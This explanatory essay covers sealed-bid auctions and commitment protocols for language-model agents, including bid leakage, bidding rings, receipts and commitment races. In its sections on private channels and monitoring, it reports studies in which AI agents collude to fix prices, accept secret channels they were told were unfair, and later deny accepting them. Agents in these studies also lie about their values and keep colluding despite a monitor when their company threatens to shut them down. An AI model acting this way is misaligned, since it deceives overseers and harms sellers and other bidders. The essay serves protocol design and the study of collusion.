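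In a rising-clock auction, the price goes up step by step and each bidder decides whether to stay or leave. GPT-4o's error fell from 10.7% in the sealed version to 0.8% with the clock, and to 0.5% with a closed clock, which doesn't show bidders when their rivals leave. Seeing rivals leave therefore can't explain the improvement.

An auctioneer can get the benefit of a rising-clock auction while keeping bids sealed. Shah and colleagues told some bidders in a sealed second-price auction to treat their bid as the price at which they would leave a rising clock. This brought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku closer to truthful bidding. It didn't help Gemini 2.0 Flash, which already bid nearly truthfully.

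The same paper has some evidence that agents wait to bid when waiting helps them. In a simulated marketplace modelled on eBay, bidders placed 63% of the decisive bids in the last scheduled period when the auction ended at a fixed time, and 7% when a late bid would extend it. People on eBay and early Amazon showed the same pattern, so the model may be reproducing behaviour described in its training data. Either way, the agents would be trying to bid last, when a leaked bid is most useful.

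Sealing can also leave an agent unsure how much to charge. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) puts one language-model seller in a market with three programmed rivals and 24 customers. In each round, all four sellers make offers to every customer without seeing one another's, and afterwards they learn only the winning offer. A winning seller can't tell how much more it could have charged.

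Over about 79 rounds, the most profitable of the 11 models, Claude Opus 4.6, made $2,976, less than a third of what it could have earned with perfect hindsight. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 77.9% of its contests to Opus 4.6's 67.8%, but made only $2,614 because it charged too little. Profit depended heavily on how long a model reasoned. GPT-5.4, for example, earned $266 with reasoning turned off and $1,936 at its high setting. Thompson sampling, a simple learning method from 1933, earned $1,426 using only win-or-lose feedback, beating nine of the 21 model configurations.

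### Telling agents more about their rivals

Language models may react to information about their rivals even when it shouldn't affect their bids. *InfoBid* (2025) simulated second-price auctions in which bidders estimated their values from what the seller disclosed. With full information, they bid exactly their estimates. High-value bidders tended to bid less than their estimates when the seller told them they were in the high group, although strong competition is no reason to underbid in a second-price auction.

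The most detailed evidence comes from *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models. One of its settings is a double auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each buyer submits a bid and each seller an asking price, all at once, and no one can revise. The rules pair the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price, and the auction stops at the first pair that fails.

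The bids stay hidden in every version of the experiment, but how much the agents know about one another's values and costs varies. In one version they know only how the buyers rank by value and the sellers by cost, and in another they know the exact numbers. The table gives the gains from trade as a share of the maximum.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
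| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Suppose a buyer values the item at 90 and the seller's cost is 50. A seller who knows about the 90 may ask for 80, and a buyer who knows about the 50 may offer 60. Both would gain from trading at 70, but the auction can't match an ask of 80 with a bid of 60. Erdogan and colleagues found this pattern. With exact numbers, sellers in every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers in every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash offered less relative to their values. The pairings were nearly perfect, so the losses came from the prices. When they paired four of the models with one another, exact information reduced the gains in all six combinations, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

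This adds to the worry about protocols that publish every bid after the close. If agents bid truthfully in a second-price auction and meet again the next day, they would have nearly exact information about one another. The experiment didn't test repeated auctions, so it is unknown how much harm this would do.

More information sometimes helped. When two agents traded ten kinds of goods, good exchanges were harder to find, and exact values raised the gains for nine of the ten models. With two goods, the four models tested achieved nearly the maximum gain when the exact values went to a mediator, another copy of the model that proposed a deal for both sides to accept or reject. Between agents negotiating directly, rankings worked better than exact values. A mediator has the same weakness as the auctioneer in the A2A proposal, since both sides have to trust it with their private numbers.

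In bargaining over a price, exact information helped whoever spoke first. With two messages allowed, GPT-5.1 sellers who made the opening offer took 97.3% of the gains when both sides knew the exact numbers, and 68.8% when both knew only that a deal was possible.

None of these experiments let one bidder read another's bid before choosing its own, and there appears to be no published test of the same agents with and without a commitment protocol. A direct test could use the two-bidder first-price auction described at the start. The late agent would see the early bid in half the auctions and only its hash in the other half. In theory, the late agent would earn 7/24 on average in the first case and 1/6 in the second. Models that bid badly in sealed auctions might show a larger or smaller difference, so the test would need both halves.

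### Nonces from a random generator

Language models are a poor source of nonces because they are bad at choosing random strings. In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security firm Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation. It got 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times.

Suppose Alice's agent used a string like this as its nonce, and Bob knew which model and prompt produced it. He could try the most common string with every possible bid, as quickly as if she had used no nonce. By Irregular's count, this would reveal her bid 36% of the time.

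Bob could then try less common strings. SC Media's *AI-generated passwords pose security risks due to predictable patterns* reports Irregular's estimate that such passwords contain 20 to 27 bits of randomness, compared with 98 to 120 for truly random ones. If Bob treats 27 bits as 134 million equally likely nonces, the machine that computes a trillion hashes a second would need about 13 seconds to test every combination of nonce and bid.

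Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, doesn't stop the model from repeating passwords. At Claude's highest setting, ten more requests still produced the most common password twice.

Agents that can run code have access to secure random generators, but they don't always use them. According to Irregular, the coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, usually called one when asked to "generate" a password, but changing the word to "suggest" changed its behaviour. The code an agent writes can also be insecure. *CIPHER* (2026), a test of cryptographic code from language models, lists as errors nonces made from timestamps or fixed strings and the use of generators that aren't meant for security, such as Python's `random` module.

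The safest arrangement is for the agent to seal its bid by calling a small, ordinary program. The program takes the bid, draws a 128-bit nonce from the operating system's secure generator, saves both and returns only the hash, so the model can't invent, reuse or disclose the nonce.

### Keeping the bid out of messages, memory and logs

A bid can leak after the model chooses it but before anyone hashes it. A firm may use several agents for one auction, with one setting the budget, another studying past prices and a third submitting the bid. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much private information such teams pass around. It ran five models through 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business, and counted a leak whenever private data appeared somewhere the task didn't require it.

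Private data leaked into 68.8% of the messages between agents, 46.7% of the shared memory and 27.2% of the final answers. These leaks stayed inside one system, so the figures don't measure how often a rival would learn a bid. But they suggest that checking only what an agent sends outside the system would miss most of the places where its bid is written down.

Some agent frameworks make this worse. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that any step in AutoGPT can read everything in AutoGPT's memory, and that every agent in a MetaGPT workflow sees every other agent's messages. If a marketplace ran Alice's and Bob's agents in one such system, Bob's agent could read her bid directly, no matter how secure her hash was.

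Filters that search messages for an agent's exact private value offer limited protection. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) notes that agents often paraphrase these values instead of quoting them. A filter for 41000 won't catch "a little over forty thousand".

Logs need the same care as messages. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), a set of auction experiments, each bidder writes a short plan before it bids, and the software saves every plan word for word. This is useful to researchers, but in a live auction, anyone who could read the plans before the close could use them to choose a bid. A bid may also end up in an error log if the A2A checking program rejects it and returns it with an error.

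A company that runs the model for several bidders may see all their bids before the close. In Albayaydh and Zhao's test, Groq hosted both models and so processed every bid in plain text. An orchestrator, a program that starts the agents and passes messages between them, may also see every bid. Sealing can't prevent this, because the model chooses the bid before the hash exists.

A bidder can avoid depending on a shared provider by running a model on its own machines. It can also hide its final bid from the model. In a second-price auction, the best bid is what the item is worth to the agent's owner, so an ordinary program can submit it without the model. This would also have prevented the untruthful bids in the Llama test. In a first-price auction, the model could recommend bidding, say, 60% of the item's value to the owner, and a local program could calculate the bid. The provider would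 then see the percentage but not the value.

### Opening a bid after a crash

A language model can easily lose the nonce it needs to open its bid. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agents that run for days usually shorten or drop older text. A summary may keep "we bid about 41,000" but omit the nonce, and then nobody can open the commitment. The sealing program should save the bid and the nonce to disk before it posts the hash. If it posts first and crashes before saving, the bidder loses its deposit.

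The software must also read the model's bid correctly before sealing it. In the first run of the auction test with Llama 4 Scout, the software took the first number in each response as the bid, although the model sometimes began with numbered steps of reasoning. Albayaydh and Zhao noticed the error, fixed it and repeated the run. In a live sealed auction, an agent whose response began "1." would already have committed to a bid of 1 and could not have corrected it. Before creating the hash, the software should check that the number falls within a range the owner has set.

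Agents may also fail to open a bid because they never arranged to do so. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tests whether agents promise a later action without making the call needed to carry it out. An agent could tell its owner that it will open the bid after the close, then end its session without scheduling anything. The test covers single exchanges with simulated tools, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in an auction. The owner can avoid the risk by having the sealing program watch the message board and post the opening itself once it has proof that bidding has closed.

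Keeping an encrypted copy of the opening on a second machine protects against hardware failure, but each copy is another place the bid could leak from. A time-lock puzzle or a bid sealed to a drand round needs no copy.

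## Private messages between bidders

The precautions described so far protect a bid from agents its owner wants to keep out, but they don't stop bidders from working together. Bidders can agree on their bids before sealing them, show each other their sealed bids before the reveal phase, or coordinate without exchanging any messages. Commitments can't prevent an agreement, and they can help the members of a bidding ring check that everyone keeps to it.

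### Why valid seals don't show that bidders acted alone

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol value an item at 100, 90 and 60, and Alice and Bob form a bidding ring. Before the commit phase opens, their agents agree in a private message that Alice will bid to win and Bob will bid 20. Both agents then draw proper nonces, post their hashes on time and open them honestly, so every check passes.

In a second-price auction, where Alice bids her full value, the board shows bids of 100, 20 and 60. It would look the same if Bob valued the item at 20 and had never spoken to Alice. A commitment doesn't record how the bidder chose the number, so nobody can detect the agreement from the board.

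The A2A format has the same gap. Albayaydh and Zhao propose a secrecy rule that covers only the auction's own bid messages, so Alice and Bob can obey it and still discuss their bids in an ordinary message or over another connection.

### A ring in a second-price auction

Without the ring, Alice bids 100, pays Bob's bid of 90 and gains 10. With the ring, she still bids 100 but pays Carol's bid of 60 and gains 40, so the seller receives 30 less.

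Bob can't profit by breaking the agreement. To win, he would have to bid more than 100, and he would then pay 100 for something worth 90 to him. Any bid between 60 and 100 would lose and only raise Alice's price. Alice keeps her own bid at 100, so she takes no risk by trusting him.

Bob doesn't gain by keeping the agreement either, so a ring usually pays its losing members. *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants* describes an arrangement that Graham and Marshall published in 1987. The members hold a private auction, called a knockout, and only the highest bidder goes on to the real auction. That bidder pays the ring's organiser whatever the ring saved it. The organiser pays every member a fixed sum in advance, set so that the organiser breaks even on average.

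In the example, Alice pays 60 to the seller and 30 to the organiser. Her total is 90, the same as without the ring, so she has no more reason to understate her value to the ring than in an honest second-price auction. The members could also use hash commitments to stop one another from cheating in the knockout.

### Why sealing weakens a first-price ring

In a first-price auction, Alice benefits from Bob holding back only if she lowers her own bid, which makes it easier for Bob to outbid her. Leyton-Brown and colleagues give this as the usual explanation for why bidding rings are harder to sustain in first-price auctions.

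Suppose bids are whole numbers, Carol bids her full 60, and Alice and Bob know each other's values. Without the ring, Alice has to bid 91 to be sure of beating Bob, and she gains 9. If Bob stays out, she can bid 61 and gain 39. But Bob knows she will bid 61, so he can secretly commit to 62, win, and gain 28.

| Before any payments within the ring | Alice gains | Bob gains | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
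| Second-price, no ring | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Second-price, ring | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| First-price, no ring | 9 | 0 | 91 |
| First-price, Bob keeps the agreement | 39 | 0 | 61 |
| First-price, Bob cheats | 0 | 28 | 62 |

In an open ascending auction, Alice would see Bob's bid and outbid him, so he would gain nothing by cheating. With sealed bids, she would not see his bid until the reveal phase, when she could no longer respond.

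Alice could pay Bob to stay out, but he would want at least 28, because that is what he could earn by cheating. She would keep at most 11 of her 39, only 2 more than she would earn by competing honestly. Bob would also have to trust her to pay him after the auction.

Sealing also makes it harder for the ring to exploit Carol. Alice can bid 61 only if she knows that Carol will bid 60. If she knows only that Carol's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 60, her best bid is 50, and Carol beats her one time in six.

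### How an opening becomes a receipt

Alice can't trust Bob when his bid is sealed, but he can use his commitment to prove it to her. He commits first, to a bid of 20, and privately sends Alice the 20 and his nonce. She hashes them with his name and the auction number and compares the result with his commitment on the board. If they match, she can safely commit to 61, because the binding property that protects the seller also stops Bob from opening his commitment as any other bid.

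Bob's opening is a receipt, which is evidence that lets a bidder prove to someone else what its sealed bid contains. It works with every kind of seal described so far:

- With a Pedersen commitment, Bob hands over his bid and nonce, as he does with a hash.
- With a time-lock puzzle, he hands over his bid and the random exponent he used to make it.
- With a bid sealed to a drand round, he hands over the message and the random string σ, from which Alice can recompute everything he posted.

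Li and colleagues point out that an honest bidder's timed commitment stays confidential even if the solver, the auctioneer and every other bidder collude, and they add that this effectively prevents bribery. The guarantee protects Carol, who wants to keep her bid secret, but it doesn't stop Bob from selling his. He can prove what he bid by showing the buyer the bid and random exponent that open his commitment in the ordinary way.

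A receipt proves what a particular commitment contains, but not that Bob hasn't posted another one under a false name. If the seller admits only three known bidders, Alice can rule this out by counting the commitments. In an auction open to anyone, a fourth commitment could belong to Bob or to a stranger. A deposit wouldn't discourage Bob, since he would open the winning bid and get the deposit back.

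### Punishing a cheat after the reveal

Public openings also show a ring who kept the agreement. After the reveal phase, Alice can see that Bob bid 62 instead of 20. In a single auction she learns this too late to respond, but if they bid in the same auctions regularly, she can stop cooperating.

Suppose the two bidders bid for a similar item every week, and each bidder's value stays the same. They take turns winning at 61, and the one whose turn it isn't stays out. If either cheats, they go back to competing in every later auction. Let δ be the probability that another auction follows the current one.

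When it is Alice's turn, Bob can cheat and gain 28. He then earns nothing afterwards, because Alice outbids him every week. If he keeps the agreement, he gains 29 on each of his own turns, which is worth an average of

29δ / (1 − δ²).

This is more than 28 if δ is above about 0.61.

Alice has less to lose, because she would win the later auctions anyway and gain 9 each time. If she cheats when it is Bob's turn, she earns 38 immediately and 9 in every auction after that, for a total of

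38 + 9δ / (1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement earns her 39δ / (1 − δ²), which is more than she would get by breaking it only if δ is above about 0.74. The ring therefore holds without payments if the two bidders have at least a three-in-four chance of meeting again after each auction.

The threat works only if Alice can find out who cheated. If a second-price auction announced only a price of 85, she would know that somebody had bid 85, but not whether it was Bob or a newcomer. She could find out from the published losing bids. Even if bidders use fresh pseudonyms, she can ask Bob for a receipt after the auction and treat a refusal as an admission.

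### Rings that keep bids off the board

A losing member of a ring can stay out of the auction instead of submitting a low bid, which leaves fewer commitments for the other bidders to count. If Carol values the item at 0.6, uses the number of commitments as N, and bids (N − 1)/N of her value, Bob's absence lowers N from 3 to 2 and her bid from 0.40 to 0.30.

Carol is more careful in Leyton-Brown and colleagues' model of a single first-price auction. Everyone sees how many bids there are. Outsiders don't know how many bids a ring has held back or how many rings exist, but they know rings are possible and allow for that when they bid. The paper describes an arrangement in which invited agents choose to join a ring, members report their values honestly, and the winning member pays the organiser. Members, organisers and outsiders all gain, while the seller earns less.

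This arrangement breaks down if members can enter undetected shill bids. It also needs the auctioneer to announce the winner, because the organiser otherwise doesn't know whom to charge. Hiding the winner's name doesn't stop every ring, though. According to Leyton-Brown and colleagues, an earlier design by Marshall and Marx works without that announcement.

A ring member can also use false names to take more than its share of the gains. Suppose Alice and Bob split their saving of 30 equally, 15 each. If Bob joins under two names, he collects two of three shares, or 20. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) calls a ring efficient if the member with the highest value wins and the members divide all the gains from colluding. It shows that no efficient ring is safe from members with false names, so a ring that strangers can join has to give up part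 of its gains to be safe. A ring of agents with known owners doesn't have this problem.

### What agents do with a private channel

Several experiments gave language-model agents a private message channel and measured how they used it. None used cryptographic commitments, so the experiments show how readily agents collude but don't test whether sealing bids makes a difference.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a metals market with five buyers and five sellers, all language models. Each lot was worth 100 to a buyer and 80 to a seller, so the competitive price was 90. In each of 30 rounds, agents could post or withdraw bids and asking prices, and matched pairs traded at the midpoint. In half the sessions, each seller could send one message per round to the other sellers. The prompt didn't suggest using the channel to fix prices.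 Each condition ran for ten sessions with GPT-4.1.

| | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers can message each other | 90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | 450.60 (380.92 to 521.33) |
| No messages | 87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | 612.82 (385.01 to 919.44) |

Sellers who could message each other privately asked for higher prices, and their asking prices grew closer together over the session. A second model, which scored the sellers' reasoning without seeing their messages, also found more signs of coordination. But the two groups' intervals for the trade price overlap, and the colluding sellers earned less in total because they had agreed to ask for more than the buyers would pay. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests that they sold roughly 43 lots, compared with about 79 for sellers without private messages.

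Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents playing Liar's Bar would accept a private channel described to them as secret and unfair to the other players. In this four-player bluffing game, players lay cards face down and claim what they are, and only the next player can challenge the claim. An agent could refuse the channel, and so could the partner it chose.

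Ten of the twelve models accepted the channel at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When the offer didn't mention unfairness, Qwen accepted 58% of the time and Claude always accepted. When the offer raised ethical concerns instead, the larger models rarely accepted.

Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small open-weight models play 31 games using the channel, in which they exchanged 1,869 messages. In 79.6% of the messages, an agent revealed its private cards to its partner, and 73.7% contained a pact not to challenge each other. The partners' challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score per game rose from 10.33 to 31.80.

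A hidden hand of cards is similar to a sealed bid, and these agents revealed their cards in four out of five messages. The comparison is limited because the experimenters proposed the alliance, the models were small, and players could not prove that they were telling the truth about their cards. A bidder in a hash-based auction, however, could prove what it had bid.

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) let two agents talk for three rounds before committing to stated values. Each agent had a private true value, and the two had to divide 100 tokens in proportion to the values they stated. In one published run, Claude Opus 4.7 played both sides, with true values of 1 and 80 and no penalty for lying.

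If both had told the truth, the first agent would have received about 1.2 tokens and the second about 98.8. The first agent proposed that both commit to 1, which would have split the tokens equally, but the second refused because 1 was false for it. The first then proposed that both commit to 10, which was false for both. The second refused again, said it would commit its true value of 80 and invited the first to match it. Both committed to 80, and each received 50 tokens.

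Hash commitments would have changed nothing here, because both agents wanted to commit to the number they had discussed. The second agent also gave up almost 49 tokens by inviting the first to match it. This single example doesn't show how often such deals happen. Zaman and colleagues ran 5,400 bargaining sessions with six models and counted a lie whenever an agent overstated its value by more than 10%. Opus 4.7 lied in 11.9% of its cases. A large enough penalty reduced lying to almost zero in five of the six models, but the experimenters could impose it only because they knew the true values, which a seller doesn't.

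### Coordinating without a message

Bidders can sometimes coordinate on a number they can all see. Leyton-Brown and colleagues describe a result by McAfee and McMillan about a bidding ring whose members can't pay one another. The members all bid the reserve price and let the auctioneer's tie-breaking rule determine the winner. Agents might not need to discuss this, because the seller publishes the reserve price.

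Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol agree to bid the reserve price of 50 in a first-price auction, and Alice values the item at 100. If they all bid 50, Alice wins a third of the time and gains 16.7 on average. If she bids 51 instead, she wins every time and gains 49. Because the bids are sealed, the others can't see hers in time to respond, so the agreement won't last in a single auction. In a series of auctions with published openings, they would see the 51 and could punish her by competing in later auctions.

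In the market simulation by Agrawal and colleagues, the reasoning of sellers who could not message each other showed some willingness to cooperate, but these sellers stopped charging above the competitive price after the first ten rounds. Their average price of 87.71 was below the competitive level. Agents could react to one another's open bids and asking prices, which should make coordination without messages easier than sealed bids would.

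There is only weak evidence that agents built on the same model coordinate more easily, though they might, since they tend to reason alike. In another experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, the average price was 91.44 when all the sellers ran on GPT-4.1, 88.63 when all ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 89.37 with a mixture. The intervals overlap, and the differences may come more from each model's own tendencies than from the sellers' similarity to one another.

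In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can coordinate through numbers alone. Pairs of GPT-4o agents played four standard games in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. In some runs, the researchers told the agents to communicate only through sequences of ten numbers that had no agreed meaning. In others, the agents used English, sent nothing or received random numbers. Each pairing played 50 single-round games and 20 ten-round games under each condition.

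The numbers that agents sent as signals were much less random than numbers they produced without that purpose, but the signals had a limited and mixed effect on behaviour. In single rounds, they made no visible difference in one game and sometimes reduced cooperation in two others. In the ten-round games, Buscemi and colleagues compared how cooperation changed over time with how it changed when agents used English. The correlation was 0.49 for agents that sent decimal signals and 0.44 for agents that sent nothing. The agents were told to signal, so the experiment doesn't show that bidders would start doing so by themselves. The researchers left out other models they had tried because those models played inconsistently.

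### Deals between a bidder and the auctioneer

An auctioneer can also make private deals with bidders. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2024) studies auctions for space on a blockchain, where the auctioneer is the operator who chooses the transactions in the next block. Ethereum's rule sets a public price and destroys users' payments, so the operator earns nothing from them. Earlier researchers had shown that the operator can't gain by adding fake bids or leaving out real ones when space is plentiful.

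But the operator can announce elsewhere that it will leave out anyone who doesn't also pay it a private fee. It loses nothing by doing this, because it earns nothing by being honest. The fee works like a reserve price outside the official rules. If users' values minus the public price are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a fee of 50 earns the operator an average of 25 per user, as the reserve price did in the earlier single-bidder example.

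Ganesh and colleagues suggest letting the auctioneer set the reserve price openly in a second-price auction with encrypted bids. The auctioneer can then earn as much by following the rules as it could by running a private auction on the side.

This doesn't prevent a deal between the auctioneer and a single bidder. Suppose Carol values the item at 60 and faces one rival, whose value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. If she bids 60, she and the seller together always end up with 60: either she gets the item or the rival pays 60 for it. If she bids 80 instead, the rival buys the item for 80 a fifth of the time, and she keeps it otherwise. Together they then receive an average of

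0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64.

They can share the extra 4. Neither of them has to know the rival's bid, so sealing it doesn't help.

Ganesh and colleagues prove that no useful auction can, at the same time, make honesty the best choice for bidders and the auctioneer, remove any gain from private threats and fees, and prevent the auctioneer from profiting jointly with a bidder. They consider the last condition most relevant when one company is both auctioneer and bidder. Strangers would first have to agree on how to share the gain, and each would have a reason to mislead the other.

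### Auctions that give bidders no receipt

In 2002, Masayuki Abe and Koutarou Suzuki proposed a sealed-bid auction in which a bidder can't prove what it bid. The auction uses Pedersen commitments, but each bidder has its own h and knows the secret exponent that links h to g, so it can open its commitment as any bid.

In the earlier toy example, Bob could bid 4 with nonce 7 and show Alice a bid of 1 with nonce 6, which fits the same commitment. Her check succeeds, but she learns nothing about his real bid because she knows he could have produced a matching opening for any bid.

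The seller now needs another way to hold Bob to his bid. Bob splits the real opening into shares and sends them to several auctioneers over channels that nobody else can observe. The auctioneers open the bids together, and Bob can't change his bid after sending the shares.

This protects the seller against rings that depend on receipts, but it has several costs:

- Bidders have to trust that too few auctioneers will collude to read the bids early. With hash commitments they don't have to trust anyone for this.
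- The losing bids have to stay closed. If the auctioneers published all the bids, the publication itself would show Alice what Bob had bid.
- Alice must not be able to watch Bob prepare his bid. This is hard to guarantee for software agents, since Bob could run his agent on her computer or on hardware that vouches for what it sent.

Receipt-freeness also protects honest bidders from threats. An auctioneer who controls the board could refuse any commitment unless the bidder first opens it privately. With ordinary hashes, bidders who comply reveal their bids. If an opening can't prove what someone bid, the auctioneer has no reason to ask for it.

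It doesn't help against the second-price ring. Bob had no reason to cheat there, so Alice never needed a receipt.

### Protocols that carry no extra messages

In 2005, Matt Lepinski, Silvio Micali and abhi shelat proposed collusion-free protocols to address a broader problem. Ordinary secure protocols limit the damage that dishonest participants can do together, but don't stop them from using the protocol to coordinate. A collusion-free protocol gives them no more opportunity to coordinate than they would have if a trusted person collected everyone's choices privately and announced the result.

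The construction relies on physical envelopes as well as cryptography, and it assumes that the participants can't communicate in any other way while the protocol runs. Players in separate rooms could meet that condition, but agents on the internet can't, because Alice's agent can reach Bob's through other services.

A marketplace could come closer to preventing private messages by running all the bidders' agents on its own machines and blocking outside connections until the auction ends. The bidders would then have to trust the marketplace with their unsealed bids. This setup also wouldn't undo any agreements the agents' owners had made beforehand.

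### Reserve prices and hidden losing bids

A reserve price limits what a ring can save, even if the seller doesn't detect the ring. In the second-price example, a reserve of 80 makes Alice pay 80 instead of 60 and cuts the ring's saving from 30 to 10. But if the seller guesses badly and sets the reserve at 110, nobody buys the item.

The two-bidder example from the beginning, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, shows the trade-off more generally. If both bidders join one ring, the seller in effect faces a single buyer with the higher of the two values. That value is above a reserve price r with probability 1 − r², and the ring never pays more than r. The seller's expected revenue is therefore

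r × (1 − r²),

which is largest when r is 1/√3, or about 0.577.

| Reserve price | Expected revenue if the two compete | Expected revenue if they form a ring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.375 |
| 0.577 | 0.410 | 0.385 |

With a reserve price of 0.5, the seller earns more from a ring than it would from honest bidders with no reserve price. This reserve price is also the best choice if the bidders compete, so the seller doesn't have to know whether there is a ring. However, the item goes unsold a quarter of the time. The calculation assumes that the seller knows how bidders' values are distributed, and a ring that bids low for long enough can mislead a seller that estimates values from past bids.

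Hiding the losing bids makes it harder for a ring of colluding bidders to punish its members. The Cryptobazaar protocol by Novakovic and colleagues reveals only the two highest bids, so it would hide most of the losing ones. But a member who cheats the ring in a first-price auction wins, so the ring can still identify the cheat from the published result. To prevent this, the seller would also have to withhold the winner's name and bid, which makes it harder for honest bidders to check the result. Nakamura and Okamoto showed that hiding too much about the losing bids can let a dishonest seller raise the price undetected.

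### Monitoring the agents' messages

Agrawal and colleagues also tested a monitor, another model that read the sellers' messages each round and scored them for collusion. The prompt included a warning to sellers that they could lose their trading licences. If the monitor gave its highest score, the sellers could send only five characters per message from then on.

With the monitor, the average price fell from 90.52 to 86.24. But the monitor had almost no effect when the prompt also contained a message from the company's chief executive threatening to shut down agents that didn't keep their profit margins healthy. Prices then averaged 96.26 without the monitor and 96.16 with it. An agent's instructions from its own company can outweigh a warning from a regulator, at least for GPT-4.1 in this simulation.

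A monitor also has to see the messages. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that when agents of different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. They distinguish agents under one organisation, agents of several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. The simulated market was like the second arrangement, since the monitor could read every message. In an open auction, the seller sees the message board, but Alice's and Bob's owners each see only their own agent's logs, and neither will hand them over if they want the ring.

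Asking the agents isn't reliable either. Zeng and Rudzicz found that, when only their public report was visible, some recent frontier models denied having accepted the secret tool, although the record showed they had. Agents can also hide signals in messages that look harmless, so a clean transcript doesn't prove they acted independently.

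## Sealed commitments in bargaining

A member of a bidding ring may want to show its partner what it has sealed. In bargaining, almost every agent has a reason to show its sealed demand to its rival, because a rival who sees that the demand can no longer change may have to accept it.

In bargaining, the advantage usually goes to the agent that moves first, whereas in a first-price auction it goes to the agent that moves last. In the earlier example, Alice and Bob each demand a share of 100 and get nothing if their demands add up to more. If Alice binds herself to 90 and proves it, Bob's best reply is to ask for 10. Alice gains because Bob conditions his demand on hers.

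The other difference is that two sealed bids always produce a winner, while two sealed demands can add up to more than the amount being split. If Alice and Bob each seal a demand for 60 out of 100, both get nothing. They also can't work out from the rules which demands to expect. If Alice expects Bob to ask for 30, she should ask for 70, and if Bob expects her to ask for 70, he should ask for 30. The same reasoning supports every other way to split 100.

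### The race to commit

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 essay *The Commitment Races problem* considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat when fighting would be worse, and makes threats whenever it expects the other side to give in. Two agents like this will each try to commit before the other does.

An agent loses the race to commit if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, so the exact time of each commitment matters little. If messages take a minute to arrive, two agents that commit within the same minute do so without knowing of each other's commitment. Their demands can then clash, just as sealed demands can.

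The race also gives agents less time to think. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide early to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

Suppose Alice and Bob divide 100, but Bob has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Alice 66.7 and Bob 33.3, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If Alice's agent insists on her Kalai-Smorodinsky share and Bob's agent insists on his Nash share, their demands add up to 116.7. Each demand is unfair by the other agent's standard, and neither agent can lower its demand.

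One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that a program can bind itself by changing its own code, which people can't do, and that some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. He holds these claims weakly and isn't certain the problem is big.

Another reply is that a sensible agent would sometimes refuse unfair demands. If Bob thinks 50 is fair and Alice has committed to demanding 60, he can accept with a probability just below 5/6. She then gets slightly less than 50 on average, so she gains nothing by asking for 60. Bob gets about 33 on average, instead of the 40 he would get by always accepting. His policy deters Alice only if she foresees it. If she expected him to give in, she has already committed to 60, and about one time in six both get nothing.

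### Chicken with sealed moves

Sealing the demands removes the reward for going first, but it has a drawback, as a game of chicken shows. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either dares or swerves. The table gives Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob dares | Bob swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Alice dares | −100, −100 | 10, −20 |
| Alice swerves | −20, 10 | −20, −20 |

If Alice moves first and Bob sees her move, she dares and he swerves. She gets 10, he gets −20, and nobody crashes.

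Now suppose both post hash commitments to their moves and open them together. Let p be the probability that Bob dares. Alice gets −20 if she swerves. If she dares, she expects

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p.

The two are equal when p = 3/11, or about 27%. If each driver dares with that probability, neither can do better by changing. They crash with probability 9/121, or about 7.4%, and each has an expected payoff of −20.

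Bob therefore does no better with sealed commitments than he did by moving second, while Alice does worse by 30. She loses the advantage of moving first because some games end in crashes and in 53% of games both players swerve when only one needed to.

The sealed game also has two one-sided equilibria, in which one driver always dares and the other always swerves. If both expect Alice to dare and Bob to swerve, each does best by doing so. But sealing their moves doesn't help them form the same expectation. If each expects the other to swerve, both dare and crash.

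They could use a public coin toss, such as the next value from a randomness beacon, to choose between the two. The chosen driver dares and the other swerves. Neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys. If both obey, they never crash and each gets −5 on average. This works only if neither driver has bound itself to a move before the toss.

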